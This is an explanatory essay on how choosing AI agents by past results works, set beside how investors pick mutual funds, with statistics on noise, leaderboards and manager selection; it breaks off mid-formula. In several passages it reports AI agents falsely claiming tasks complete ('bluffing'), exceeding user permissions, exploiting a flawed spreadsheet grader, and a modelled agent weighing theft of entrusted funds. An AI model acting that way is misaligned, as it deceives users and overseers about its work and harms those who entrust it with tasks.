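# How choosing AI agents by their past results shapes what the agents do

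## What does a user see when choosing an AI agent?

An AI agent is a software system, built on an AI model, that carries out tasks for someone. It takes on a job, such as building a website or finding the fault in a program, whereas a plain chatbot answers a question. To do the job, the agent plans steps, runs commands, searches the web, writes files and returns a result. The person, firm or other software that hands over the job is the delegator (economists say "principal").

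Users have many agents to choose from and usually no good way to test them first, so they go by each agent's track record, meaning the ratings, rankings and past outcomes they can see. A track record reflects the agent's competence, which is the average quality of the results it would deliver over many tasks of a given kind. It also contains noise, the part of an outcome that comes from luck or from how hard the task happened to be. Once enough users choose this way, their choices create selection pressure, a tendency for behaviour that wins work to become more common even if no user was looking for it.

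Investors have picked mutual funds by past returns for decades, and economists have studied what happened to the clients and how the managers responded. The evidence on choosing AI agents this way is more recent, and much of it comes from experiments in 2025 and 2026 in which agents compete for work.

### How people find an agent

Much of what a user sees is word of mouth. Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning*, observe that AI models already have reputations, based on benchmark scores (results on standard tests) and general impressions, that separate leaders from laggards. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economic analysis of markets with AI agents, expect benchmarks and recommendations to continue to be used together, and think consumers are right to worry that developers game the benchmarks. Users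 also rely on their own experience. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (2026) describes users who shift their requests between competing services depending on how earlier requests went.

An automatic router chooses the model instead of the user. This software assigns each request to a model based on some mix of expected quality, cost and speed. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it put a router into ChatGPT and said it trained the router partly on which answers users preferred and on when they switched models by hand. Users' choices still affect such a system, but only in aggregate, and no single user sees the record.

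A program, rather than a person, may choose the agent. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tested AI shopping agents and found that they prefer lower prices, higher ratings and more reviews, and also favour products in the top row of the page. An agent that hires other agents would probably use the same cues.

The information users see when choosing an agent varies a lot. The simplest kind is a star rating. G2 (2026), a site where businesses review software, reports an average of 4.5 stars out of 5 for tools that build AI agents, and counts 91% of the year's reviews as positive or balanced. With an average that high, stars do little to distinguish a very good product from a decent one. The length of the comments is more informative. Of the reviewers, 43.5% wrote at least one and a half times as much about what they liked as about what they disliked, and only 9% did the reverse. Buyers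 who gave up in the first week may never have written a review. A star rating also doesn't show which tasks the reviewer had in mind or whether anyone checked the output.

Arena, a company that runs public leaderboards, goes about it more carefully. According to Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, every major AI lab uses its leaderboard, and its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026. On most of Arena's boards a user sees two anonymous answers and picks the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into ratings. For agents, whose jobs can run to hundreds of turns, Arena does something else. A user brings a real task, and the software hands it to a model drawn at random, whose name the user does not learn. As of November 2026 Arena scores the session on four signals:

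- whether the user confirms that the task is done
- whether the user's praise outweighs the complaints
- whether the next response satisfies the user after a correction
- how few retries the model needs after one of its own commands fails

The headline figure is the plain average of the four, measured against the average model.

The best thing about this design is that it assigns models at random, so every model gets the same mix of jobs on average. On an ordinary marketplace, a well-known agent may attract harder or easier jobs than its rivals, so its record reflects those jobs as well as its competence. With random assignment, the difference in results between a model's sessions and the average model's sessions estimates the model's own contribution. Arena counted 160,480 tasks in one week, which is enough to average out a lot of luck.

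The figure does not measure whether the work was right. Three of the four signals are user reactions, and a user can be pleased with something broken. Arena describes a rare failure called "bluffing", in which an agent leaves part of the job undone and presents the whole as complete. A user who doesn't notice will click "approve". Arena counts false claims of completion, along with actions that go beyond what the user allowed, in a separate index that does not affect the headline score. The ranking also covers only the model that decides which tools to call, while a buyer gets that model inside a harness, the software that supplies its tools and instructions. When Arena tested 21 pairings of model and harness on coding work, the choice of harness could change the cost considerably even where success rates were similar.

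ERC-8004, a public standard for listing agents, is much rougher. It has been in use since January 2026 on Ethereum, a blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep jointly and no single owner controls). The text of the standard, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, provides for three registries. An Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes the agent. A Reputation Registry stores feedback from clients. A Validation Registry is meant to hold independent checks of an agent's work, for instance by someone who runs the job again.

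Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every identity and feedback entry on Ethereum and two other blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, up to 13 May 2026. They counted 173,473 registered agents. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description file that named at least one service. Reviewers may enter practically any number under any label, so the same field holds marks out of 5, marks out of 100, yes-or-no flags and dollar revenues, and an average of them is meaningless. Under the label "review" on Ethereum, for example, the median was 4 and the upper quartile 86, because some reviewers marked out of 5 and others out of 100. Xiong and colleagues also flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as coordinated fake accounts. Liu (2026), in *A dataset of early blockchain-registered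 AI agents on Ethereum*, examined the first 10,000 agents on Ethereum, all registered within eight hours. Liu found readable descriptions for 72 of them and traced 65.8% of the feedback to one address.

Only the Validation Registry would give a delegator evidence about the work itself, and Xiong and colleagues found no working deployment of it on any of the three blockchains. The Ethereum standard includes the caveat that the system cannot guarantee that an agent's advertised abilities work.

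### Why seeing the result is often not enough

Users often still can't judge an agent's quality after the first job, when they have the work in hand. Economists call a service a credence good if the buyer cannot judge its quality even after using it, as is often the case with car repair and medical treatment. Much of what agents do is like this because of why people delegate. According to Shahidi and colleagues, people use an agent because it decides better than they would, or because it decides about as well, or somewhat worse, for far less effort. Users who delegate because they lack knowledge can't check the result, and for those who delegate to save time, checking would use up the time saved.

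Users also can't see some of the work. Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent may change files in the background while the user reads only the closing message. That message may be false. In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks working with a group of agents and trying to make them fail. In several cases, the agents reported a task as complete when the state of the system showed they had not finished it. Other faults, such as a security hole in a program that otherwise runs well, take months to surface.

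Even if the user can judge the result perfectly, they can't tell from it what produced it. Zhang and colleagues describe this with a simple model in which an agent has a type $\theta$, its ability, and takes an action $a$, its effort. Together these produce a job worth $Z(\theta, a)$, which is partly random. The client observes $Z$ but neither $\theta$ nor $a$, so any payment can depend only on $Z$. In this model, an agent's reputation is what clients believe about $\theta$ after seeing the agent's history.

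When an AI agent returns a market report with a wrong figure, the user can't tell from the figure whether the cause was a lack of competence, a lack of effort or bad luck. The model may misread tables and do so again next week, in which case it would make sense to switch agents. It may read tables well but have skipped a check because its developer capped the computing power for each job, and then paying for more computing would be sensible. Or the only source it found may have contained a misprint, which would give the user no reason to change anything.

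An AI agent's effort is mostly computing, meaning how many attempts it makes and how often it checks them. It costs the provider money, and the user cannot see it. It can also go into needlessly long answers, which Zhang and colleagues note are profitable because many providers charge by the token (a fragment of text, often part of a word). An agent's usual effort does show up in its average results, and to that extent it is part of the agent's competence. It is harder to catch a provider that quietly cuts effort after winning a customer, because the agent's earlier results stay on display.

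### How users' choices reach the agents

The simplest way that choosing agents by past results shapes them is that people keep and copy what succeeds. An agent that clients like gets more jobs, other developers borrow its design, and agents that lose their customers disappear. This can happen very fast with software, because one agent can work on many jobs at once, limited mainly by the cost of computing. The ERC-8004 listings suggest how easily agents can be copied. Among 98,702 agents with a usable description, Xiong and colleagues found only 14,530 distinct texts, and the fifty most common covered 77.3% of the agents. However, these are mass registrations from templates, and nobody has shown that the templates were the ones that served clients best.

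Developers can also tune an agent directly towards whatever wins users, without waiting for the market to select for it. The clearest case so far is the image model FLUX.2-dev. Arena describes a system trained on five million votes from its own users, originally collected to measure models, which lifted FLUX.2-dev to second place on the live text-to-image leaderboard. The pictures may well be better, but the model would also have climbed if the training had merely picked up what catches a voter's eye, and nobody can tell from the leaderboard which happened.

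Finally, an agent that knows its record matters may act to protect it. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) treats reputation as a form of capital. The agent in its model has a score $F$ and a maturity $M$, which measures how much evidence supports the score. The volume of business $v(F, M)$ that clients entrust to the agent grows with both. In each period, the agent can work honestly, earn a fee on that volume and spend money on quality, which raises its future score. Or it can cheat once, keep part of what clients entrusted to it, and continue with a damaged reputation or a new identity.

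In an invented example, clients entrust an agent with $10,000 each period and pay a 2% fee. Honest work earns the agent $200 per period, minus the cost of maintaining quality. If the agent could steal half the money, cheating would bring in $5,000 at once. A better reputation can both discourage and encourage cheating, because it increases the fees the agent stands to lose and the amount it could steal.

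Only this last route requires an agent with goals. It has to track its record, recognize that the record affects its future work, and act accordingly. Zhang and colleagues argue that agents will need this kind of reasoning to compete for jobs, but a model of how a calculating agent would behave isn't evidence that today's agents reason this way. Copying and tuning would work just as well on a program that had no information about being rated.

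### When choosing has little effect

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three requirements for natural selection, which apply to software as readily as to animals. Agents must differ in some behaviour, later agents must inherit it from earlier ones, and agents that show it must end up with more work or more copies than agents that do not.

Suppose that half the agents on a market start work at once and the other half ask a clarifying question first. Each month users keep 90% of the agents that start at once and 80% of those that ask, and developers fill the gaps with copies of the survivors. After one month the agents that start at once make up 53% of the market, and after ten months 76%. An equation due to George Price gives the general rule for exact copying:

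$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w}$$

Here $z$ is 1 for an agent with the behaviour and 0 for an agent without it, $w$ is the number of successors an agent leaves, and a bar marks an average. The behaviour spreads if agents that have it are chosen more often than agents that don't. The formula has no term for whether the behaviour improves an agent's work, so any improvement affects the spread only as far as users can see the difference and act on it.

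Any of the conditions can fail. An assistant that comes bundled with a phone or an office suite keeps its users because it is already there, so a poor one may spread as widely as a good one. Whoever bought the suite made the choice, and that person may care more about price or security than about the agent. Shahidi and colleagues add that a platform may shut out rival agents, leaving its users with no alternative.

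The agents on a long list of products can differ less than a user might expect. Many agent companies build on foundation models, the large general-purpose models of firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Shahidi and colleagues name Decagon, Harvey and Sierra among the companies that adapt other firms' models. If a flaw in an agent's behavior comes from the underlying model, switching to another company's agent built on the same model will not get rid of it.

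When a developer replaces the model behind an agent but keeps the agent's name, part of the record a user sees may no longer describe how the agent behaves. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* reports that buying behaviour shifted between versions of a model from the same provider.

Stronger models don't get more use inside Arena's own agent service, because it draws models at random and gives the weakest as many sessions as the strongest. Selection pressure arises only when developers and buyers read the ranking and act on it. The pressure must be weaker still on ERC-8004, because few of the listed agents offer a service and a good score can therefore attract hardly any work.

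### How a mutual fund works

A mutual fund pools money from many clients and invests it, usually in shares or bonds. Each client owns part of the pool. In an ordinary fund, clients can buy in or cash out on any business day, at a price based on the value of the fund's holdings. A fund manager, who may be one person or a team, decides what to buy and sell.

Clients compare a fund's return with a benchmark index, a published basket of securities chosen and weighted by fixed rules. For large American companies, this is usually the S&P 500. If a fund returns 9% in a year when its index returns 11%, the client would have done better in an index fund, which holds the basket and charges very little. An active fund charges more because its manager tries to beat the index.

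The company behind the fund normally earns a percentage of the assets, whatever the return. A fund with $1 billion and a 1% annual fee brings in $10 million a year. If the manager beats the index by two percentage points, the extra return adds $20 million to the fund and $200,000 to the yearly fees. If the good year also attracts $300 million from new clients, the fees rise by a further $3 million, fifteen times as much. Good performance therefore raises the company's income mostly by attracting new money. American law allows mutual funds to charge for performance, provided the fee falls after bad results as much as it rises after good ones, but few funds do so.

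Economists call the money that clients put in or take out fund flows, and they can work them out without asking a single client. If $A_t$ is the fund's assets at the end of a year and $r_t$ its return over that year, the flow as a share of the starting assets is

$$\text{flow}_t = \frac{A_t - A_{t-1}(1 + r_t)}{A_{t-1}}$$

A fund that grows from $1 billion to $1.3 billion in a year with a 10% return has taken in $200 million, or 20% of its starting assets.

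This is a large part of why funds are the best-documented case of delegation by track record. Past results, clients' reactions and managers' next moves are all recorded in the same units for thousands of funds. The Center for Research in Security Prices in Chicago keeps a database of American funds that goes back to the early 1960s and includes funds that have closed. Leaving those out would make the average fund look better than it was. Few AI companies publish similar records of how much work each agent received and how well it went. A fund's client also has a large advantage over an agent's user, because the fund's return is an exact number that nobody disputes. The remaining uncertainty is how much of that return the manager's skill explains.

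## How much does a track record say about competence?

The same uncertainty applies to an AI agent's record. Statisticians write the score that a user sees as competence plus noise:

$$X_i = \theta_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $X_i$ is agent $i$'s score, such as the share of its tasks that went well, $\theta_i$ is its competence, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise that averages to zero over many tasks. The user knows $X_i$ and wants to know $\theta_i$.

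### A perfect record after ten tasks

Suppose a user can choose among 110 agents, of which 100 succeed on 80% of tasks and 10 succeed on 90%. Each agent does ten tasks, and the user looks for a perfect record. An 80% agent succeeds on all ten with probability $0.8^{10} = 0.107$, so about 11 of them have perfect records. A 90% agent does so with probability $0.9^{10} = 0.349$, which adds 3 or 4 more. Only about a quarter of the perfect records therefore belong to the better agents.

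A better agent is more than three times as likely as an ordinary one to have a perfect record, but there are ten times as many ordinary agents. Each success multiplies the odds that an agent is one of the better ones by 1.125 (0.9/0.8). Each failure halves those odds (0.1/0.2), which cancels about six successes. The odds start at 1 to 10, so an agent needs 20 successes in a row before it is more likely than not to be a better one. A user who required 20 straight successes would turn away almost nine in ten of the better agents, because only 12% of them get through 20 tasks without a failure.

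### The share of a score that reflects competence

The general rule uses variance, the average squared distance of a set of numbers from their mean. If noise is unrelated to competence, the two variances add up, and the share of the variation in scores that reflects competence is

$$R = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\theta)}{\mathrm{Var}(\theta) + \sigma^2/n}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise on one task and $n$ is the number of tasks per agent. Among the 110 agents, $\mathrm{Var}(\theta)$ is 0.00083 and $\sigma^2$ is about 0.154, which makes $R$ equal to $n/(n+186)$. After ten tasks, 5% of the variation in scores reflects competence and 95% is luck. It takes 186 tasks per agent to reach half, and after 1,000 tasks the share is 84%.

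The same number gives the best estimate of an agent's competence. The best straight-line prediction of $\theta$ from $X$ has slope $\mathrm{Cov}(\theta, X)/\mathrm{Var}(X)$. The noise is unrelated to $\theta$, so the covariance is just $\mathrm{Var}(\theta)$ and the slope is $R$. With $\mu$ for the average competence of the group, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta_i = \mu + R\,(X_i - \mu)$$

This is shrinkage, which pulls each score towards the group average, more strongly when the record is short. The average of the 110 agents is 80.9%. A score of 90% becomes an estimate of 81.4% if it comes from ten tasks, 84.1% from 100 tasks and 88.6% from 1,000. In practice nobody knows $\mu$ or the variances, so statisticians estimate them from all the records together, a method called *empirical Bayes*. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) uses it to correct the results of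 experiments that people picked because the results looked good.

For an agent with a perfect record on ten tasks, the formula gives an expected competence of 81.9%. The exact answer is slightly higher, 82.5%, because the agents in this example come in just two known kinds. Either way, the user gains little by choosing an agent with a perfect record. Such an agent scored 19 points above the average but is, on average, only 1.5 points more competent than an agent drawn at random.

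### How many tasks it takes to tell two agents apart

A user may only want to know which of two agents is better. The usual standard is a test that finds a difference 5% of the time when there is none (5% significance) and detects a real one 80% of the time (80% power). For success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of tasks each agent must do is roughly

$$n \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

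Telling an agent with an 80% success rate from one with a 90% rate takes about 200 tasks per agent, and telling 80% from 85% takes about 900. The number of tasks needed is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so halving the gap roughly quadruples it. Telling 80% from 81% would take about 25,000 tasks per agent, far more than most users will ever assign.

### Why the best score is too high

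An agent at the top of a ranking probably got there through both competence and luck. The more agents there are, and the closer they are in competence, the more of the top score is luck. This effect, called the winner's curse, inflates the top score even when the ranking puts the right agent first. If the 110 agents did 100 tasks each, the leader would almost certainly be one of the ten better ones, but it would score about 94% when its competence is 90%.

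In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much luck inflates the top scores on public leaderboards. They drew thousands of random samples of a benchmark's tasks and ranked the entries on each one. They then measured how far the score of each sample's winner exceeded that entry's score on the full set of tasks, and adjusted the excess for sample size to get their estimate.

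SWE-bench Verified is a test of 500 real software problems. In February 2026 its leaderboard had 173 entries, two of which shared first place with 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimate that luck accounts for 0.9 points of that score, which leaves 78.3%. That correction is small, but it is larger than 7 of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025. In the resampled rankings, the two leaders came first 30.5% and 29.0% of the time, and the third-place entry 26.4%. Xu and colleagues put 13 entries in a top group whose order the test can't determine.

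Top scores are less accurate on short tests. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. The largest correction was for an instruction-following test with 50 tasks, where 19 of 81 models shared the top group. To check the method, Xu and colleagues ranked models on half of the tasks and scored them again on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. It accounts only for luck in which tasks are in the test, not for luck in a single attempt at each task or for developers who try many variants and publish the best.

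### Do winning funds keep winning?

Mutual fund rankings can be followed into later years to check whether they reflect skill. S&P Dow Jones Indices, which publishes the results annually, earns licence fees from index funds, so it has an interest in active managers looking bad, but its data include funds that have closed. The year-end 2025 *U.S. Persistence Scorecard*, by Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues, tracks the large-cap funds (funds that invest in large companies) with the best returns in 2023. Of the 173 funds in the top quarter that year, 29% (about 50) stayed there in both 2024 and 2025. If rankings were pure chance, each fund would have had a one-in-four chance each year, and only 6.25% (about 11) would be expected to stay for both.

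This looks like strong evidence of skill, but the same figure in the previous year's report was 0%. Longer periods look bad as well:

| Large-cap funds | Stayed | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Top quarter in 2023, and in each of the next two years | 29% | 6.25% |
| Top half in 2023, and in each of the next two years | 49% | 25% |
| Top quarter in 2021, and in each of the next four years | 0% | 0.4% |
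| Top half in 2021, and in each of the next four years | 4.5% | 6.25% |

The 0% for the top quarter over five years means little by itself, since fewer than one of the 164 funds would be expected to stay there by chance. But all of them had dropped out of the top quarter by the end of 2023, when chance would have left about ten. Ganti and colleagues also compared the three years to December 2022 with the three years to December 2025. Among large-cap funds, 6% of those in the top quarter in the first period were in the top quarter in the second, compared with 49% of those that had been in the bottom quarter.

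The most likely explanation for such reversals is that funds with a similar style hold similar shares, so they rise together while the style is in favour and fall together afterwards. Neither independent luck nor lasting skill would produce this pattern. This shared noise can last for years and affect dozens of funds, so the success of fifty funds that stay on top together may reflect little more than one lucky bet. An agent's record has the same weakness if all its tasks were of one kind that happened to suit it.

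A fund's five-year record was about as good as chance at predicting whether it would finish in the top half again. Of the large-cap funds in the top half over one five-year period, 40% were there again over a second, separate one. Ganti and colleagues compare this with the 50% expected by chance, which is a little unfair because a quarter of the funds had closed, merged or changed style in the meantime. Of those that remained, 53% were in the top half again. For all American share funds, the figure is 47%.

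### Choosing between versions of one agent

Developers meet the same problem when they try to improve an agent. One common method, called agent evolution, changes the model's instructions but not the model itself. A program writes new instructions, the agent tries some tasks with them, and the program keeps them if the score goes up. Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, studied seven such methods on six models, using more than ten million model calls. They argue that the programs do write some good instructions, but that agent evolution stalls because the scores are too noisy to identify them.

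Zeng and colleagues tested the choosing step by itself. They collected 100 "skills" (short written guides for the agent) and had the agent use each one on 11 tasks from Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. The selector saw one attempt per skill on each task. They measured the skills' real quality on further attempts that the selector had not seen.

When the selector chose between two skills by their scores, it picked the better one 49.7% of the time, about what chance would give. Skills that made the agent worse were 30.5% of the pool but 62.1% of those the selector accepted. The 62.1% figure has a margin of 43 points either way, so it is unclear whether selecting by score was worse than accepting skills at random.

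Zeng and colleagues also asked a language model to pick the better skill after reading the full record of each attempt, but didn't tell it whether the attempt had passed. It chose correctly between 45% and 49% of the time, depending on how they asked. The model was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had also done the tasks, and a stronger model might do better.

This was a hard test for any selector. A single attempt gives only a pass or a fail, so two equally good skills tie at least half the time, and a tie gives the selector no basis for choosing. Real evolution programs add up results from more tasks, so Zeng and colleagues also took complete runs of two methods and retested every version of the agent eight times per task. The agents had improved by 6.9 to 9.0 points on the programs' own scores, but on the new tests the change ranged from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 3.2. The earlier gains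 came from keeping whichever version got lucky in each round, so they didn't carry over to the new tests.

The best of 100 scores is also subject to the winner's curse, so a high top score is weak evidence that good skills existed in the first place. In a separate pool of 100 skills, the best had a success rate of 57.5% over 160 attempts, against an average of 49.2%, but luck alone could produce most or all of that lead. Zeng and colleagues provide better evidence by comparing the real pool with a simulated one in which all 100 skills were equally good. When they picked the best skill for each task, the estimated success rate was 3.4 points higher in the real pool, so the skills did differ in quality, but only slightly.

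When one of the methods averaged 16 attempts per task before each decision, instead of relying on a single attempt, the average final score over 16 runs rose from 61.4% to 64.4%, and the best run's score rose from 64.8% to 72.7%. With single attempts, an ordinary version sometimes got a very high score by luck, and no later version could beat it.

A change that adds 30 points spreads even when scores are noisy, but changes this large are often tricks. SpreadsheetBench, a test of spreadsheet work, had a grading program that treated every formula as an empty cell. Agents evolved on it learned to write plain numbers in place of formulas, which raised their scores by about 30 points. Zeng and colleagues looked at the largest gains on twelve benchmarks and repaired the grading wherever they found a flaw of this kind. The median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. Selection by noisy scores thus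 tends to miss small real improvements and keep large effects, whether or not they make the agent better at the job.

### Agents can repeat the same tasks

One may object that funds are a poor guide to AI agents. Nobody can rerun 2023 to see whether a fund manager was lucky, but a tester can give an agent the same task fifty times and give its rivals that task too.

Repeated runs show how much an agent's score depends on luck. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Switching off the deliberate randomness in the model's choice of words did not remove this variation. Two runs usually diverged within the first few percent of the text, and that small difference led to a different approach. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on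 an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% all five times. A user who tries such an agent once on each of a few jobs therefore learns very little about its competence.

Testers can reduce this luck in two ways. They can average several attempts at each task, and they can compare two agents task by task. The second method works because hard tasks lower both scores, and that shared part cancels out in the difference:

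$$\mathrm{Var}(A - B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, B)$$

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example with 164 programming problems and models that solve about half of them. If a tester compares overall scores from one attempt per problem, two models must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging repeated attempts lowers it to between 2 and 4. The remaining uncertainty comes from which problems happen to be in the test. Repeated attempts can't reduce it, and it matters to a user whose own tasks are different.

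Averaging still takes many runs when the gap is small. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), summarising calculations by Bjarnason and colleagues, reports that a tester needs about 9 runs of the 500 tasks to detect a 2-point gain and about 36 to detect a 1-point gain.

### Agents differ more than funds do

The second part of the objection is that agents vary widely in ability. $R$ depends heavily on how spread out the competences are, and the 110 agents in the example are nearly equal in competence. If their competences were instead spread around 50% with a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 15 points, ten tasks each would bring $R$ to about 50%, up from 5%.

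This share can be even higher on real leaderboards. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimated it for nine agent benchmarks, using a version of the formula that treats tasks, models and harnesses as separate sources of variation. For complete agents, each a fixed model in a fixed harness, the share was between 0.935 and 0.994, so these rankings are mostly signal rather than noise.

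In two repeated tests, agents' overall results were more stable than their results on individual tasks. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) tested eight agents three times on making programs run faster. An agent's reward on the same task varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points on average, but the same agents came first, second and last every time. Their average scores ranged from 12% to 36%, so the large gaps between agents persisted despite the variation. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times and got mixed results on 16 of 32 test cases, but the agent's overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a scale of 100.

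So a good public test can separate strong agents from weak ones, and in this respect users of AI agents are much better off than clients of funds. The test helps less in choosing among the leading agents, whose scores are close together. The user also has to get the same agent that the testers ran. When Hardy and colleagues asked how well the benchmarks rank the underlying models regardless of harness, the share fell to between 0.148 and 0.841. Adding more tasks hardly helps. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of using websites, even an unlimited number of tasks would raise the share only from 0.148 to 0.153, because the uncertainty comes from having tried too few harnesses.

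A record also depends on what earlier users told the agent. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) varied several parts of an agent's set-up on four tasks. On every task, the information in the agent's instructions had a larger effect than the choice of model. An agent that earned its record with careful instructions may therefore do worse for a user who writes vague ones.

### New versions make old records stale

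All of this assumes that competence stays the same while the record builds up. An agent's competence often changes, even if the company that sells it changes nothing. Developers interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) reported that an update by the model's provider could make their whole system better or worse with no change to their own code or instructions. Other components change too. *StaleBench* (2026), a test of the memory systems that agents use, found that one product had dropped an important step between releases. It argues that a leaderboard must fix and publish the version of every system it scores, because even a minor release can remove the feature under test while the documentation stays the same.

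The agent's surroundings can change as well. *Experience Rot* (2026) gave agents a task that used a calendar tool, then renamed the tool's "attendees" field to "guests" without notice. Agents that remembered their earlier success kept using the old name, even though they could see the new description. After silent changes of this kind, their success rate fell to 23%, while agents with no experience mostly succeeded. These agents' past success was therefore a reason to expect them to fail once the tool had changed.

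Agents that change often may not stay the same long enough for a fair comparison. Telling an 80% success rate from a 90% one takes about 200 tasks per agent. A firm that gives each of two agents ten jobs a month needs 20 months to get there, and either agent may have a new model several times before then. If the firm counts only the jobs since the last update, it may have just ten results per agent, which mostly reflect luck. If it counts every job, it is partly judging versions that are no longer in use. The best compromise is to give recent results more weight, and how much more depends on how fast competence changes compared with how noisy each result is.

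## Do people chase recent results, and does it cost them?

Mutual fund investors weigh recent results heavily and move money into funds that have just done well, a habit known as return chasing. The term can also describe a firm that moves its jobs to whichever agent did best last month. Return chasing looks expensive because last year's fund ranking is a poor predictor of next year's. Economists disagree about how much it has cost investors, and one recent estimate is close to zero.

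### What clients respond to

A fund can have a good year for reasons that have nothing to do with its manager. If share prices in general rise by 10%, a fund whose holdings swing 1.3 times as much as the market should gain about 13% without any skill on the manager's part. If it gains 14%, it beats the market by 4 points, but only 1 point remains after allowing for market risk. Economists call this remainder alpha. Stricter measures of alpha also subtract gains that came from small companies, cheap companies, recent winners or one industry happening to do well.

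Barber, Huang and Odean (2016), in *Which Factors Matter to Investors?*, compared how well six such measures predict flows of money among US stock funds. Alpha adjusted for market risk alone predicted flows best, with an effect about double that of the next best measure, the fund's return minus the market's. So clients as a group mostly don't reward a manager for taking more market risk in a good year. But they respond to gains from small companies or a booming industry nearly as strongly as to alpha, although they could have bought many of those gains cheaply through an index fund. Wealthier clients, and clients who bought their funds directly instead of through a broker, made this mistake less.

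Few clients probably estimate market risk themselves, and Barber and colleagues call the mechanism a mystery. One possible explanation is the star rating that Morningstar, a research company, gives funds based on their past returns. These ratings strongly affect where clients put their money, but the pattern remained when Barber and colleagues accounted for them. In *Beyond Returns*, Ling, Ma and Yao side with Ben-David and colleagues (2022), who later argued that clients use only ratings and raw past returns. The two accounts are hard to separate because the signals overlap heavily. Presentation also matters. Barber and colleagues cite earlier findings that funds attracted money by renaming themselves after a fashionable style, and that about a third of active American share funds named a benchmark index that didn't match their actual style.

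Even the shape of the price chart has an effect. Ling and colleagues measured it over five years with

$$\frac{(P_0 + P_5)/2 - P_{\text{avg}}}{P_{\text{avg}}}$$

where $P_0$ and $P_5$ are the first and last prices of a fund share and $P_{\text{avg}}$ is the average of the monthly prices. Take two funds that both go from $10 to $15. One stays low for years and climbs at the end, so its average price is $11.50 and its score is +8.7%. The other climbs early and then levels off, with an average of $13.50 and a score of −7.4%. Anyone who held either fund for the five years earned the same. But across 3,806 active American share funds from 1980 to 2023, a score one standard deviation higher went with extra inflows of 0.34% of the fund's assets per month, or $3.4 million for a fund of $1 billion. Funds with high scores did not do better afterwards.

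Easy jobs make an AI agent look better than it is, just as a good year for small companies makes a small-company fund look better than it is.

### Do professionals choose better?

Pension funds, unions and foundations that hire outside firms to invest their money are called plan sponsors. They have staff, consultants and a formal selection process, so they should be less likely to be swayed by a lucky streak. Amit Goyal and Sunil Wahal tested this in *The Selection and Termination of Investment Management Firms by Plan Sponsors* (2008). Their 2006 draft covered 8,204 hirings and 910 firings by 3,591 sponsors between 1994 and 2003, according to LeCompte's *Hiring and Firing Investment Managers*.

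For American shares, the managers whom sponsors hired had beaten their benchmarks by a total of 12.0% over the three years before they were hired, and beat them by 0.7% over the three years after. Managers whom sponsors fired for poor returns went on to beat their benchmarks by 4.3%. In the 660 cases where Goyal and Wahal could match a firing with the hiring that replaced it, the sponsor would on average have earned more by not switching. In the published version, the fired managers would have done about as well as the new ones. Either result counts against switching, because selling one portfolio and buying another costs money. Wahal told AZ Big Media, a business news site, that this can take as much as 2% of the assets.

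The professionals did succeed in some cases. In international shares, the new managers had beaten their benchmarks by 15.5% before they were hired and still beat them by 9.8% afterwards. Sponsors of large plans also did better than the rest, gaining 3.2% over three years.

*Choosing Investment Managers* (Goyal, Wahal and Yavuz, 2023) compares the managers that sponsors hired with others who offered the same kind of investment in the same year. Unlike a before-and-after comparison, this can show whether a better choice was available. The study covers 5,245 decisions by 1,336 American sponsors between 2002 and 2017. A typical candidate had about a 1% chance of being hired. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of past performance raised that chance by about 29%, and a personal connection to the sponsor raised it by about 18%. Neither helped the sponsor, and over the next three years the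 hired managers trailed the ones passed over by a total of 0.93%.

That shortfall came entirely from public pension systems, whose choices trailed by 1.17%. For all other sponsors, the difference was indistinguishable from zero. Professionals who chose by past results therefore seem to have done about as well as if they had picked from the list at random, and somewhat worse at public pension systems.

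### How much does chasing cost fund clients?

The best-known estimate comes from Morningstar's *Mind the Gap 2026* (Ptak, 2026), which covers almost 23,000 American funds over the ten years to December 2025. The funds returned 9.9% a year, while the average dollar in them earned 8.7%. Newspapers and advisers often attribute this gap of 1.2 percentage points to investors buying high and selling low.

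The two figures answer different questions. The 9.9% is what a client would have earned by investing a lump sum at the start and leaving it alone. The 8.7% is an internal rate of return, also called a dollar-weighted return. It is the constant rate $r$ at which the starting assets $A_0$, together with the money $F_t$ that clients added or withdrew each month, would have grown into the final assets $A_T$:

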